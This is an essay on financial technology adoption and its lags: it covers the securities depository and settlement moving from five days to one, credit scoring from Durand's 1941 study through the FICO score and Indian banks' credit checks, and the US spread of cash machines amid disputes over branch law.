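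The exchange had begun work on a depository before the crisis. Its Central Certificate Service held brokers' certificates in a vault, all registered in the name of one nominee. To deliver 100 shares, a selling firm sent an instruction, and a computer moved 100 shares from the seller's account to the buyer's while the certificates stayed in the vault. In November 1967 the exchange's board cancelled another computer project to free staff and money for this one. The service opened in June 1968 with the shares of four companies and covered about 1,200 eligible issues by February 1969, but operational problems limited its use until August.

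Brokers did not have to use the service, yet by mid-1971, three years after its first use, more than 75% of eligible deliveries between member firms were book entries. That was a short lag by the standards of cheque processing. But a joint committee of banks and brokers estimated in January 1971 that the service handled only 22% of all New York deliveries of the securities it covered. Banks had only limited access to it, and about a third of all deliveries involved individual investors.

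Book-entry settlement also required a common way to identify each security, because brokers often disagreed about what they had bought. William Jaenike, a former chairman of the Depository Trust Company, dates the effort to 1964, when the American Bankers Association formed the Committee on Uniform Security Identification Procedures (CUSIP). The committee gave each security a standard number, which served the same purpose as the magnetic-ink numbers on cheques. By 1971 the exchanges had adopted its recommendations, and the SEC was urging them to make the number compulsory on certificates from spring 1972.

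Congress passed the Securities Investor Protection Act in December 1970. It created a fund that covered each customer of a failed broker for up to $50,000, including at most $20,000 for cash. The Act ordered the SEC to study the industry's unsafe practices but did not require any firm to automate. In that study, the SEC asked Congress for authority over depositories and transfer agents.

Turning the exchange's service into a depository for the whole industry required agreement among the two New York exchanges, the over-the-counter dealers' association and ten large New York banks. They signed a memorandum committing themselves to it in September 1971. They also needed changes in state law, since some states' rules could prevent banks from placing the securities they held in trust with a depository. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) took over the service in 1973. Congress extended this privately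 built system through the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, which gave the SEC the authority it had sought and directed it to end the physical movement of certificates in settlement between brokers.

Today a clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so a broker no longer depends on the firm it traded with. The clearing house reduces each member's trades in a security to a single amount to deliver or receive, and the member's payments to a single sum. DTC then moves the securities by book entry. It still holds some as certificates, and by 2017 it had custody of securities worth $54.2 trillion, according to the SEC (2022).

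### From five days to one

In the 1920s, when far fewer people traded, American markets settled trades in one day. The settlement period grew with the volume of trades, and computers later made it possible to shorten it again. Practitioners write the period as T+1 or T+3, where T is the day of the trade.

| Change | Earliest evidence that it was feasible | What led to it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
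| T+5 to T+3 | 1971 estimates for a depository | 1987 crash, then a 1993 SEC rule | June 1995 |
| T+3 to T+2 | By 2012, an industry study | Industry campaign, then a 2017 SEC rule | September 2017 |
| T+2 to T+1 | 2000 industry plan | Market turmoil in 2020 and 2021, then a 2023 SEC rule | May 2024 |
| T+2 to T+1 in the EU | American switch in 2024 | EU law | 11 October 2027 |

At the SEC's conference in June 1971, the bank and broker committee said that a depository could cut the settlement period from five days to three. Rockwell added that it could fall to one day with "locked-in" trades, in which a computer records a single agreed version of the deal when it is made. Three-day settlement came 24 years after the conference, and one-day settlement 53 years after it. Both lags are upper limits, because the speakers were predicting what a system could do before anyone had run one. The national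 depository and clearing system were in place by the late 1970s, and counting from then shortens each lag by about six years.

The stock market crash of October 1987 led to the first reduction in settlement time, from five days to three. A task force under John Bachmann, the head of a brokerage, reported in 1992 that "time equals risk". If a broker buys $100 million of shares a day, five-day settlement leaves $500 million of purchases unpaid at any moment, and one-day settlement leaves $100 million. If the broker fails, the clearing house must resell the shares, perhaps at a lower price. The task force asked for three-day settlement by 1994. In 1993 the SEC adopted a rule requiring it and gave firms until June 1995 to comply.

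The industry itself then took up one-day settlement. Its trade association estimated in 2000 that an $8 billion investment would save $2.7 billion a year, recovering the cost in three years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, firms postponed the plan to focus on keeping their systems running in an emergency. In 2012 DTC's parent company commissioned a study that found two-day settlement much cheaper and quicker to achieve, because firms could mostly speed up existing steps, whereas one-day settlement needed new systems that could process trades almost immediately.

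Trades by large investors were the main difficulty. A pension fund may buy shares through a broker but keep them at a custodian bank, so three organisations have to agree on the details. The broker sends a confirmation, and the fund or its manager approves it in a step called affirmation. In 2021 only 68% of trades were affirmed on the day they were made, and some firms still sent the details by fax or email. Foreign investors in distant time zones also had fewer working hours to correct errors and arrange payment.

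The final rule, which the SEC (2023) published in March 2023, introduced next-day settlement and required brokers to have written agreements or procedures for completing affirmations by the end of the trading day. It also required the companies that match trades electronically to promote processing without manual steps and to report their progress every year.

### Whether crises and deadlines shortened the lag

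A single broker could not have shortened the settlement period for its own trades, however good its systems were, because the other side also had to be ready. SEC rules set only a latest day, and two firms were free to agree on an earlier one, but the industry lacked a common date. By the industry's own figures, the one-day plan of 2000 would have paid for itself in three years. It lapsed without a binding deadline, and the market did not reach one-day settlement for another 24 years. This is the best evidence that firms would not have shortened the period on their own.

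The evidence that crises help is weaker. The paperwork crisis brought forward spending on the depository, but work on the depository and on standard numbers was already under way. Fails had also fallen to $1.4 billion by August 1969, while the Central Certificate Service was still having trouble. Lower volume and new exchange rules helped. One rule forced firms to close out old fails by buying the missing shares, and another counted old fails against a firm's capital. The crisis also lengthened the settlement period, which stayed at five days for 27 years. The attacks of 2001 helped to bring about the law that ended paper cheque collection, but they delayed faster settlement.

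The move to two-day settlement is the best counter-example to the claim. No crisis preceded it. Brokers, funds and DTC's parent formed a steering group in 2014 and in 2015 named the third quarter of 2017 as their target. The SEC proposed its rule more than a year later and set its deadline for September 2017, within that quarter. The industry also recommended one-day settlement in December 2021, two months before the SEC proposed it, though by then the market turmoil of 2020 and 2021 had drawn attention to settlement risk. In both cases the SEC's rule bound firms that might otherwise have lagged, but the industry had done much of the planning. Deadlines seem to matter more than crises, and to work faster when the main firms already want the change.

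The European switch will test this, because it has a deadline but no settlement crisis behind it. The EU, Britain and Switzerland all plan to move in October 2027 (Jakubowski 2026, *UK and Europe enter final year before T+1 settlement transition*). EU firms must change how they confirm and allocate trades before the main switch (Salvador 2026, *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations*). In one survey, 58% of firms had formal plans, more than double the share six months earlier (Asset Servicing Times, *Firms accelerate preparations for the T+1 transition next year, survey finds*). Research for DTC's parent found in October 2026 that 68% of firms still matched some trades by hand (Jakubowski 2026, *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition*).

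## Credit scoring in consumer lending, 1941 to the 1990s

A lender could score applicants from its own records, so credit scoring did not need the cooperation between firms that machine sorting of cheques and faster settlement had required. Even so, it took about twenty years after the first commercial scoring system, in 1958, for most large American lenders to use one.

A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Before scoring, a loan officer decided each case from experience, often using the "three C's" of character, capacity and capital. Many lenders also set minimum requirements, such as a certain length of time in a job. Failing one could cost an applicant the loan despite other strengths, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

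### How a scorecard works

Analysts build a scorecard from a lender's past loans, which they divide into good loans, where the borrower repaid, and bad ones. They then compare the borrowers in the two groups. In this invented example, the lender has three facts about each borrower:

| Fact on the application | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more in current job | 80% | 60% | +8 |
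| Under two years in current job | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| Has a bank account | 60% | 30% | +20 |
| Has no bank account | 40% | 70% | −16 |
| Owns home | 50% | 25% | +20 |
| Rents home | 50% | 75% | −12 |

The points come from the ratio of the two shares:

points = 20 × log₂(share of good loans ÷ share of bad loans)

On this scale, each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. Every applicant starts at 100, which represents the lender's average odds of ten good loans to one bad. An applicant with one year in her job, a bank account and her own home scores 100 − 20 + 20 + 20 = 120, or odds of 20 to 1. An applicant with ten years in his job, a bank account and a rented home scores 100 + 8 + 20 − 12 = 116, or about 17 to 1.

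The lender then chooses a cut-off score. If it earns $50 on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at 20 good loans for every bad one, so it sets the cut-off at 120. It accepts the homeowner and refuses the tenant. A loan officer who insisted on two years in a job would have refused the homeowner and accepted the tenant.

Simple addition exaggerates the combined effect of facts that overlap. Homeowners tend to have been in their jobs longer, so the example partly counts the same strength twice. Scorecards used in practice correct for this by estimating all the weights together. Analysts may start with hundreds of possible factors and keep eight to twelve (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004, *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*).

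### From a statistical study to a commercial product

The idea of comparing good and bad loans statistically dates from 1941, when the economist David Durand published a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (Durand, 1941) reports that 37 lenders, including banks, personal finance companies and firms that financed cars and appliances, supplied about 7,200 loan applications. Durand also had survey replies from 126 bankers and 688 retailers about the facts they relied on when granting credit.

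The loan records supported some of the lenders' beliefs and contradicted others. Borrowers who had been in their jobs a long time were better risks, as nearly all lenders thought. But the size of the down payment, which retailers had ranked as secondary, was the strongest indicator of risk in loans for cars and other goods. Women were better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives. Income made no difference in most samples of cash loans.

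Durand combined the factors into formulae that predicted repayment better than any single factor, but he expected them to interest students of statistics more than credit executives. His *Summary of Findings* (1941) explains that the formulae left out character and past payment record, for which he had no data, and that only trained mathematicians could follow them. Every loan in the samples had already passed a lender's own checks, so the formulae could help a lender refuse more people but could not identify good borrowers among those it had been turning away.

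Bill Fair and Earl Isaac developed the first commercial scorecards in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. Fishelson-Holstine reports that their early projects cut late payments by up to 20 to 30% at a similar volume of lending, or let a lender make 20 to 30% more loans at the same rate of late payment. A lender with 50 late payers among 1,000 borrowers could have had as few as 35 to 40. These figures come from the seller, since Fishelson-Holstine was a vice-president of Fair Isaac, the company the two men founded.

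The capability date and first use therefore both fall in 1958. Counting from Durand's study would add 17 years to the lag, but his method had serious gaps, and no lender had yet shown that it worked on new applicants.

### Why lenders waited

Fishelson-Holstine writes that lenders did not widely embrace scoring until the early 1970s. One reason was that each lender needed its own model. A finance company in St. Louis and a department store in Boston had different customers, so each had to collect old applications, sort the good loans from the bad and pay for the analysis. The Federal Reserve Board cites a traditional rule of thumb that a sample should contain at least 1,500 bad loans, so a lender with one bad loan in 20 would need records of 30,000 loans. A model cost a lot to set up and little to run, so it suited large lenders, and a small lender might also lack the records to build one.

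Early scorecards also lacked the information that Durand had missed. A lender knew how its own customers had paid, but for new applicants it usually had only the application form. Credit bureaux, which collect payment records from many lenders, could have supplied this information, but there were thousands of them, most covering a single town. As late as the 1960s, even the largest covered only a few cities, and lenders found their records limited and fairly expensive.

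The bureaux' files were also hard to turn into numbers. Lipartito's *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (2011) describes files with notes on marriages, divorces, lawsuits and people who had left town without paying. After the Second World War retailers wanted more of this detail because they also used it to find new customers. Computers could have sorted it, but they were still scarce in the mid-1960s.

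Loan officers had their own reason to resist credit scoring, because cut-off scores replaced decisions they had made themselves. Evidence from India, described below, suggests that this reluctance can last for years even when scores are cheap and easy to get.

### Credit cards

Loan officers could not assess credit card customers one at a time, because cardholders borrowed repeatedly in small amounts and each account earned the bank little. In the late 1950s Bank of America launched its card by posting it to some 60,000 Californians without the usual credit checks. Customers and merchants took to the card, but the bank made heavy losses in the early years. Chase Manhattan screened applicants in the traditional way and, according to Lipartito, signed up too few to persuade merchants to accept its card. Card issuers needed to approve many applicants while rejecting the worst risks, which a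 scorecard could do.

Fair Isaac built the first bank card scorecard, for Connecticut Bank and Trust. Fishelson-Holstine reports that by the end of the 1970s, 60% of the largest American banks, 70% of finance companies and most of the larger national card issuers used scoring. Scoring therefore took at most about 21 years from 1958 to reach half of the largest banks. These figures include lenders that scored only one type of credit, so the share of loan decisions based on scores was probably lower.

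Credit bureau records improved in the same period. The electronics company TRW bought a credit bureau in 1969 and put its records on a large computer that held 50 million names. Lenders who bought its reports had to supply data on their own customers in return. Each new subscriber made the records more useful to the others, a network effect that lender-specific scorecards lacked.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B

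In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act, known as Regulation B, distinguish between lenders that rely on judgement and lenders with an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. A system must meet four conditions to qualify:

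1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to assess creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it from time to time and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

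A lender may buy a qualifying system from another firm. The direct benefit of meeting the test is that the lender may award points for age, as long as being 62 or older never counts against an applicant. A lender without such a system may consider age only where it bears on a specific part of creditworthiness, such as whether retirement will cut the applicant's income before the loan ends. Being allowed to score age was probably worth little, since Durand had found older borrowers only slightly better risks than younger ones.

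The Act may have encouraged scoring more by making judgement risky. Suppose a bank refuses a married woman whose income and payment record match those of a man it accepted. If a loan officer made both decisions, the bank must show that her sex played no part, whereas with a scorecard it can produce the points, none of which depend on sex. Lipartito argues that scores based on patterns of credit use gave lenders a defence against charges of discrimination. Scores also helped lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, as the law requires. *Scoring puts up higher numbers*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, lists this among their advantages. According to Fishelson-Holstine, examiners treated frequent departures from a lender's cut-off score as a possible sign of unfair treatment.

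The Act probably did little to start the spread of scoring. Lenders began adopting it in the early 1970s, before Congress passed the Act. Card lending more than doubled during the decade, so adoption figures from the end of the 1970s can't separate the law's effect from that of card growth. Regulation B also required sampling and revalidation from lenders that wanted their scoring systems to qualify, but not from lenders that relied on judgement.

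The economist Amar Bhidé makes a different objection, that fair-lending examinations favoured generic scores bought from outside over models that lenders built themselves. Bhidé (2017) cites an FDIC guide that told examiners they need not ask for more information about a scoring system when a lender used a generic score. Lenders with their own models faced harder questions, because useful predictors such as wealth and education also tend to correlate with race, sex or age. If Bhidé is right, supervision encouraged lenders to adopt scores but discouraged them from developing better ones. The Act and its examiners probably hastened the move to scoring, which card lending had already made profitable.

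### The general-purpose score of 1989

By the late 1980s three national credit bureaux were replacing the local ones. In 1987 Management Decision Systems began selling a score calculated from bureau records alone, designed mainly to predict bankruptcy. In 1989 Fair Isaac released a score for all kinds of credit risk, which lenders soon called the FICO score.

The new score removed most of the obstacles that had held back small lenders. A bank could now buy a score for each applicant and choose a cut-off, without needing 1,500 bad loans of its own, a statistician or any history with the applicant. Fair Isaac divided the people in each bureau's files into ten groups, built a scorecard for each, and aligned the results so that a given score meant the same odds of default in every group and at every bureau.

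A shared score also let one lender describe a loan's risk to another, much as magnetic ink had let one bank read another's cheques. Investors who bought thousands of loans could sort them by score without knowing how each lender judged its customers. In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended that mortgage lenders use the score.

Lenders had no general-purpose credit score until 31 years after the first commercial scorecard. Credit bureaux first had to collect and standardise the data the score relied on, so the delay does not measure lenders' reluctance to adopt a finished product.

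### Cards, cars and small businesses

Scoring spread at very different rates across types of loan. Among the larger national card issuers it was already usual by the end of the 1970s. The 70% figure for finance companies in that period is the nearest guide to car loans, many of which those companies made, though it covers their other lending too. By 1997 scoring was common throughout consumer lending and gaining ground in mortgages, while small-business lenders were only beginning to use it, according to Mester (1997), in *What's the point of credit scoring?*

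Small-business lenders started so late because they thought scoring would not work for them. Small firms' accounts differ from trade to trade, and many are poorly kept. *Credit scoring and small business loans* (Feldman, 1997) describes bankers in rural towns who would lend only to people they knew well. Analysts then found that the owner's personal credit history strongly predicted whether the business would repay. Lenders could combine bureau data on the owner with a few facts about the firm, and most large American banks adopted this method in the mid-1990s.

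Small-business scoring therefore became possible much later than 1958. A technology can be ready for one task decades before it is ready for a similar one. Large banks adopted small-business scoring only about five to seven years after the general-purpose score appeared in 1989. Fair Isaac estimated in 1995 that scoring cut the work on an application from 8–12 hours to 30 minutes.

Across all lenders the figures were lower. BankersOnline's *Statistics, Facts & Such* reports that in about 1996 Robert Morris Associates, a lenders' trade group, put the share of financial institutions that scored small-business loans at under 10% and predicted 50% by 1998. On a logistic curve that ends at 100%, a rise from 10% to 50% in two years implies a rise from 10% to 90% in four. Banks had taken about fourteen years to cover the same range with computers. The forecast assumed that all lenders had the same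 reason to adopt scoring, but a bank with a few loans to local firms had less to gain than a national one.

Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001) found in *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* that, among large banks, credit scoring was associated with an 8.4% larger share of small-business loans in a bank's portfolio, or about $4 billion per bank. Scoring may not explain all of the difference, because banks that already wanted to expand small-business lending may have been more likely to buy scoring systems.

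### Indian banks and their existing customers

In India, credit scores became available to every bank at about the same time, and no rule required banks to use them. A law that took effect in December 2007 gave credit bureaux a firm legal basis and required banks to send them data on loans and repayments. A credit check on an applicant then cost a bank 15 to 30 US cents, less than 0.04% of the average loan. *The Relationship Dilemma* (Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan, 2019) studied how quickly banks began making these checks.

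The study used a random 1% sample from a credit bureau with records on 255 million people, covering the years ending March 2006 through March 2015. It counted a loan as checked if the bank had asked the bureau about the borrower in the 180 days before lending. It left out loans secured on gold and loans that the government required banks to make to farmers and the poor, because banks checked fewer than 3% of either kind.

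The study mainly compares state-owned banks, most of which the government had nationalised in 1969 or 1980, with new private banks, licensed after India liberalised its economy in 1991. The state-owned banks provided about 71% of bank credit and the new private banks about 21%. In each year, the state-owned banks checked at least 93% of loans to borrowers new to the bank, and the new private banks checked at least 96%. The two groups differed over customers who had borrowed from the same bank before. The table also includes old private banks, which had been too small to be nationalised.

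| Year to March | State-owned banks | New private banks | Old private banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.7% | 28% | 2% |
| 2010 | 3% | 42% | 1% |
| 2012 | 7% | 52% | 7% |
| 2014 | 15% | 63% | 11% |
| 2015 | 23% | 72% | 15% |

*Share of loans to existing borrowers that the bank made after a credit check (Mishra and colleagues)*

New private banks' use passed half of these loans about four years after the law took effect. State-owned banks' use had not reached a quarter after seven years. If it continued to grow at its 2010 to 2015 rate on a logistic curve ending at 100%, it would have reached half around 2017, a lag of about ten years.

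The earliest figures need caution. In the year to March 2006, the data class all but 164 of the state-owned banks' 32,773 loans as loans to existing borrowers. This is hard to believe and suggests that new and existing borrowers were poorly separated at first. The researchers acknowledge that the older records are less complete, and ran their statistical tests on data from after March 2012.

State-owned banks checked new customers with the bureau, so they clearly knew how to use it, yet they were slower to check existing customers. Missing scores can't be the whole explanation, because among existing customers who had a score in 2013 and 2014, state-owned banks checked 58% of applications and new private banks 97%. State ownership can't be the whole explanation either, because the old private banks behaved in the same way. Those banks were also small, so size does not explain the delay.

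Mishra and colleagues trace the habit to branch rules of the 1970s, which at one time required a bank to open four branches in underserved areas for every one in a busy city. Few rural customers had written records, so it made sense to let local loan officers rely on what they knew of a family. The new private banks started later, mostly in cities and with computers, and gave their officers less freedom. Banks that did more of their lending outside the larger towns checked existing customers less often, even when the customer lived in a city. This suggests a bank-wide habit mattered more than conditions at each branch.

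Loan officers also seem to have valued the freedom to lend without a score. When state-owned banks checked an existing borrower with the bureau, they made the loan 22% of the time if it returned a score and 59% of the time if it did not. The gap between the older banks and the new private ones was about 34 percentage points for customers of more than a year and 12 points for more recent ones. The researchers think this fits officers doing favours for familiar customers better than bribery, since an officer would not need years to judge whether a customer would pay a bribe, but they do not rule out corruption.

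The officers' personal knowledge did not lead to better loans. The study counts a loan as delinquent if a payment was more than 90 days late within the first 360 days. Among checked borrowers with a score, state-owned banks had a delinquency rate of 0.58% on loans to existing customers and 0.44% on loans to new ones. At the new private banks, the rate was 0.45% for existing customers and 0.93% for new ones.

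Of the loans that state-owned banks made without a check, 1.29% became delinquent. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been about 0.90% under the new private banks' rules for checking and approving applicants, and 0.57% if the state-owned banks had also matched the new private banks' delinquency rates on similar loans. Only the reduction to 0.90% comes from better selection, and part of that may be because banks that check are more careful in general, since checked loans did better even when the bureau had no score for the applicant.

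The older banks were slow to make these checks because they held on to a way of working that had once suited them. No regulator delayed the checks, and neither price nor missing technology can explain a gap between two customers of the same bank. Regulation did contribute indirectly to the delay, because the branch rules had helped to create the older banks' way of working decades earlier, and the central bank still seldom allowed banks to close branches in underserved areas.

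## Cash machines, 1967 to 2007

Branch rules slowed credit checks in India only indirectly, but they affected cash machines in the United States directly. Banks, regulators and courts there argued for two decades over whether a machine away from a bank's premises was itself a branch. Even so, American banks had as many machines as branches by about 1983, 14 years after the country's first machine opened. The number of machines then grew more than eightfold by 2007, mostly after 1995.

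### From vouchers to online machines

Barclays opened the first cash dispenser at its branch in Enfield, north London, in June 1967. Customers collected paper vouchers from the bank in advance, each worth £10 and carrying a faintly radioactive mark. A customer put a voucher into the machine and typed a personal number, and the machine checked the mark and paid out the cash. Staff later collected the vouchers and deducted the money from the customers' accounts, much as they did with cheques. Chemical Bank opened the first American machine in September 1969, at a branch on Long Island, New York. It took a plastic card instead of a voucher, but it only dispensed cash and had no connection to the bank's computer.

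An offline cash machine cannot check a customer's balance. If a bank lets each customer withdraw $50 a day, a customer with $20 in her account can take out $50 on Saturday and another $50 on Sunday, and on Monday the bank finds that she is $80 overdrawn. An online machine sends the card number, personal number and amount to the bank's computer, which checks the balance before approving the payment and then deducts the money at once. American banks were using both kinds in the mid-1970s, according to *Independent Bankers Ass'n of America v. Smith* (D.C. Cir. 1976), a federal appeals court decision on the branch question. Some machines connected directly to the bank's computer, while others recorded transactions on tape for the bank to read later.

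The capability date depends on which machine counts as the first. Gourlay and Pentecost start their British study in 1972 because the dispensers of 1967 took no personal cash card and could not debit an account directly. British banks had scrapped those early models by the mid-1970s. Even the later machines were clunky and unreliable in the 1970s, according to the historian Bernardo Bátiz-Lazo in the Hagley Museum's *Development of Automated Teller Machines (ATMs) from the PSFS collection* (2021). The American lags below are measured from first use in 1969, and starting from 1972 would shorten each by three years. In 1977, Citibank began a $100 million programme to install machines across New York City.

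### Whether a machine is a branch

The McFadden Act of 1927 let a national bank open branches only where state law let state banks do so. It defined a branch as a place where a bank receives deposits, pays cheques or lends money. Many states restricted or banned branches. New York, for example, barred a bank from opening a branch in a town of 50,000 people or fewer if another bank had its main office there. A cash machine in the wall of an existing branch raised no legal problem, but one in a supermarket might need the same permission as a new branch.

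In December 1974 the Comptroller of the Currency ruled that these terminals were means of communication, not branches. A national bank could install them anywhere, even in another state, after giving 30 days' notice. The Comptroller later added a 50-mile limit for terminals that a bank did not share. By July 1975, 28 national banks in 17 states had given notice of 155 terminals.

The Independent Bankers Association of America, which represented more than 7,300 banks, sued to overturn the ruling, and a district court did so in 1975. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision the following year. It held that a terminal was a branch if it performed any one of the three functions in the Act. The judges relied partly on the debates of the 1920s, when some national banks had opened "tellers' windows" that only took deposits and cashed cheques. Congress had meant the definition to cover those too. The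 judges added that without the district court's order, banks would already have been running hundreds of machines that they might then have had to dismantle.

The decision left a gap for machines that a bank neither owned nor rented, because the court had defined a branch as a facility that the bank had "established (i.e., owned or rented)" and that gave it an advantage over competitors. In November 1976 the Comptroller concluded that a national bank could let its customers use a machine that somebody else owned, and in 1982 he made this a formal regulation. Retailers were willing to own such machines. *Retail Financial Services*, a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes grocery chains building machine networks that competed directly with those of banks.

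A case from Canandaigua, a town of about 11,000 people in New York State, tested the regulation. The grocery chain Wegmans had installed a machine in its store there, and in January 1983 Marine Midland, a national bank, arranged with Wegmans for the bank's customers to use it. Canandaigua National Bank, whose main office was in the town, sued. In 1984 a district court ordered Marine Midland to stop, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the order in *Independent Bankers Association of New York State Inc v. Marine Midland Bank* (1985).

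The plaintiffs had argued that the fee Marine Midland paid for each transaction amounted to rent, but the court thought it was more like the charge for a telephone call. The court also pointed out that Wegmans could telephone the bank to check a customer's balance and then cash a cheque by hand without anyone calling the store a branch. The judges conceded that the ownership test was perhaps arbitrary, but it was clear, and banks had already built networks in reliance on it. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1986. National banks could then use shared networks across state lines without breaking the federal limits on branching (Price 2018, *The Great ATM Shakeout*).

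A national bank that wanted to own a machine away from its branches still had to apply to the OCC and pay a fee. Congress removed that requirement with a law, effective 30 September 1996, that excluded cash machines from the definition of a branch. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #772* (1997) notes that Congress had rejected a House version that would have kept the geographic limits. Some states continued to restrict machines. Iowa fought Bank One over them until a federal appeals court sided with the bank, ATM Marketplace reported.

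The records of the Philadelphia Savings Fund Society, then the largest American savings bank, show how the law could lead a bank to use worse technology. Pennsylvania treated a cash machine as a branch. In 1979 the society instead put booths in A&P supermarkets, where shop staff used a terminal that read the magnetic characters on a customer's cheque. Savings banks persuaded regulators that such booths neither held deposits nor lent money, and that the shop only passed transactions on, as the post office did for banking by mail. But the terminals were prone to abuse, and in 1981 the society replaced them with cash machines, which had become cheaper and more reliable. The branch rule explains some of the society's delay, but its managers had also been reluctant to spend heavily on unproven machines.

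### Sharing machines

Legislators in many states feared that machines would favour large banks, which could spread the cost over more customers. By 1983, 23 states had laws that required banks to share machines in some form. Typically, a bank with off-premises machines had to open them to any other bank in the state that asked, for a "reasonable fee". Laderman (1990), in *The Public Policy Implications of State Laws Pertaining to Automated Teller Machines*, tested whether these laws worked. She had no figures for transactions by state, so she compared the number of cards and machines in all 50 states in 1987, allowing for population, income and the number of banks and branches. Compulsory sharing did not give small banks' customers more service, and in some cases it may have reduced service for everyone. One possible reason, which the Justice Department had also raised, is that a bank has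 less incentive to risk money on a new network if its rivals can join once it has succeeded.

Banks shared machines even where no law required it. Every state had banks in shared networks in 1983, and by 1988 about 90% of American machines served the customers of more than one institution. The number of shared networks peaked at around 120 in the mid-1980s, halved by the mid-1990s and more than halved again over the next decade. Price reports that Fumiko Hayashi, Bin Grace Li and Zhu Wang attribute most of this decline to debit cards that worked in shops as well as at machines, since networks slow to offer them fell behind. The researchers also estimated that, of the combined gain to consumers by 2008 from debit cards and from looser rules on branching and shared machines, 57% came from the cards and 43% from deregulation. These shares depend on the assumptions of their economic model of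 the industry.

Shared networks let a bank offer cash machine services without buying any machines. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM) Network Evolution in American Retail Banking* (Kauffman and Theisen, 1991) reports interviews in which some small banks questioned whether to keep investing in machines, because their customers mainly needed a card that worked in the network. Counting only the banks that owned machines therefore misses many that offered the service, as it does with shared computers in cheque processing.

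### Which banks adopted first

Banks expected machines to save money on tellers, but the saving was uncertain. In *ATM Fees*, Stavins cites a 1995 estimate that a transaction cost 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at a teller's window. But customers use machines more often than they visit tellers and take out less money each time. If a customer replaces one teller visit with four machine visits, the bank pays $1.08 and saves nothing. Fixed costs were also high. Laderman put the cost of buying and installing one machine at $25,000 to $30,000 in about 1990, and the armoured cars and data processing for a system could cost another $200,000 a year.

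Hannan and McDowell found that larger banks were more likely to adopt cash machines in any given period, as they later were with online banking. Banks in local markets where a few firms held most of the business were also more likely to adopt, and they found that regulation mattered too. Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* also found that larger banks adopted earlier, especially those owned by holding companies. Banks were more likely to adopt when more of their local rivals already had machines. Market concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in the market had them, which suggests that early and later adoption had different causes.

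Sharma's most useful result for the branch dispute is that banks were more likely to adopt machines in states that restricted or banned branches but allowed machines off the premises. A bank that could not open a second branch in a growing suburb could put a machine there instead. The estimated effect of compulsory sharing on adoption was negative but too small to distinguish from chance.

Laderman, by contrast, found that restrictions on branching could reduce the supply of machine services under certain conditions. Sharma measured how soon each bank adopted its first machine, while Laderman measured how many cards and machines a state had in 1987. A state could have many banks that adopted early and still have few machines, particularly if most of its banks were small.

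In the 1970s a card usually worked only at the issuing bank's own machines, so the network effect operated inside each bank. In *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, Saloner and Shepard (1995) used adoptions between 1972 and 1979 to separate this effect from the ordinary advantage of having many customers. They used a bank's number of branches as a proxy for the number of places it could put machines, and its deposits as a proxy for the number of users. Banks with more branches adopted sooner, as did banks with more deposits, and in their working paper they report that branches had the larger effect. The law may explain part of the branch effect, because a bank could install a machine at an existing branch without raising the question of whether the machine itself counted as a branch.

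In Britain, which had no comparable branch dispute, many institutions never adopted cash machines. Gourlay and Pentecost followed 98 retail banks and building societies (savings institutions that mainly lend for housing). None adopted its first machine between 1989 and 1997, and 35 still had none at the end. That implies adoption levelled off at about 64%, although the paper's graph shows the share of adopters at no more than 40%. An institution's size, growth, profitability and experience with the 1967 dispensers all affected when it adopted.

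### How long the spread took

The Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* lists the number of American cash machines and bank branches for every year from 1980. The table below shows selected years.

| Year | Machines (thousands) | Branches (thousands) | Machines per branch | Share of 2007 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19 | 39 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1983 | 48 | 41 | 1.2 | 12% |
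| 1986 | 64 | 45 | 1.4 | 15% |
| 1992 | 87 | 52 | 1.7 | 21% |
| 1995 | 123 | 57 | 2.2 | 30% |
| 1999 | 227 | 64 | 3.5 | 55% |
| 2003 | 371 | 68 | 5.5 | 89% |
| 2007 | 415 | 79 | 5.3 | 100% |

The average reached one machine per branch in about 1983, 14 years after the first American machine. Many small banks had no machine then, while some large branches had several.

The lag is twice as long, about 30 years, if the end point is half of the 2007 total, or 207,500 machines. The number of machines passed that level between 1998, when there were 187,000, and 1999, when there were 227,000. It passed 10% of the 2007 total (41,500) between 1982 and 1983 and 90% (373,500) between 2003 and 2004, a span of about 21 years. On a logistic curve, it would have reached half of the 2007 total midway through that span, around the start of 1993, but the actual number then was less than a quarter of the total.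 A single S-curve does not fit the spread because growth slowed in the late 1980s and then sped up again.

A curve fitted in 1992 would have underestimated the later number of cash machines. The number grew by 37% in 1981 but by less than 4% in 1992, when it stood at 87,000. The logistic curve through the figures for 1980, 1986 and 1992 levels off at about 91,000 machines and takes twelve years to rise from 10% to 90% of that level. The actual number passed 91,000 in 1993 and was more than four times that by 2007.

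People in the industry also concluded, without fitting a curve, that the market was nearing saturation. Kauffman and Theisen were already writing of "movement toward market saturation" in 1991. Stavins reports that analysts again thought the market was saturated in 1998, when there were 187,000 machines. The number had more than doubled by 2007.

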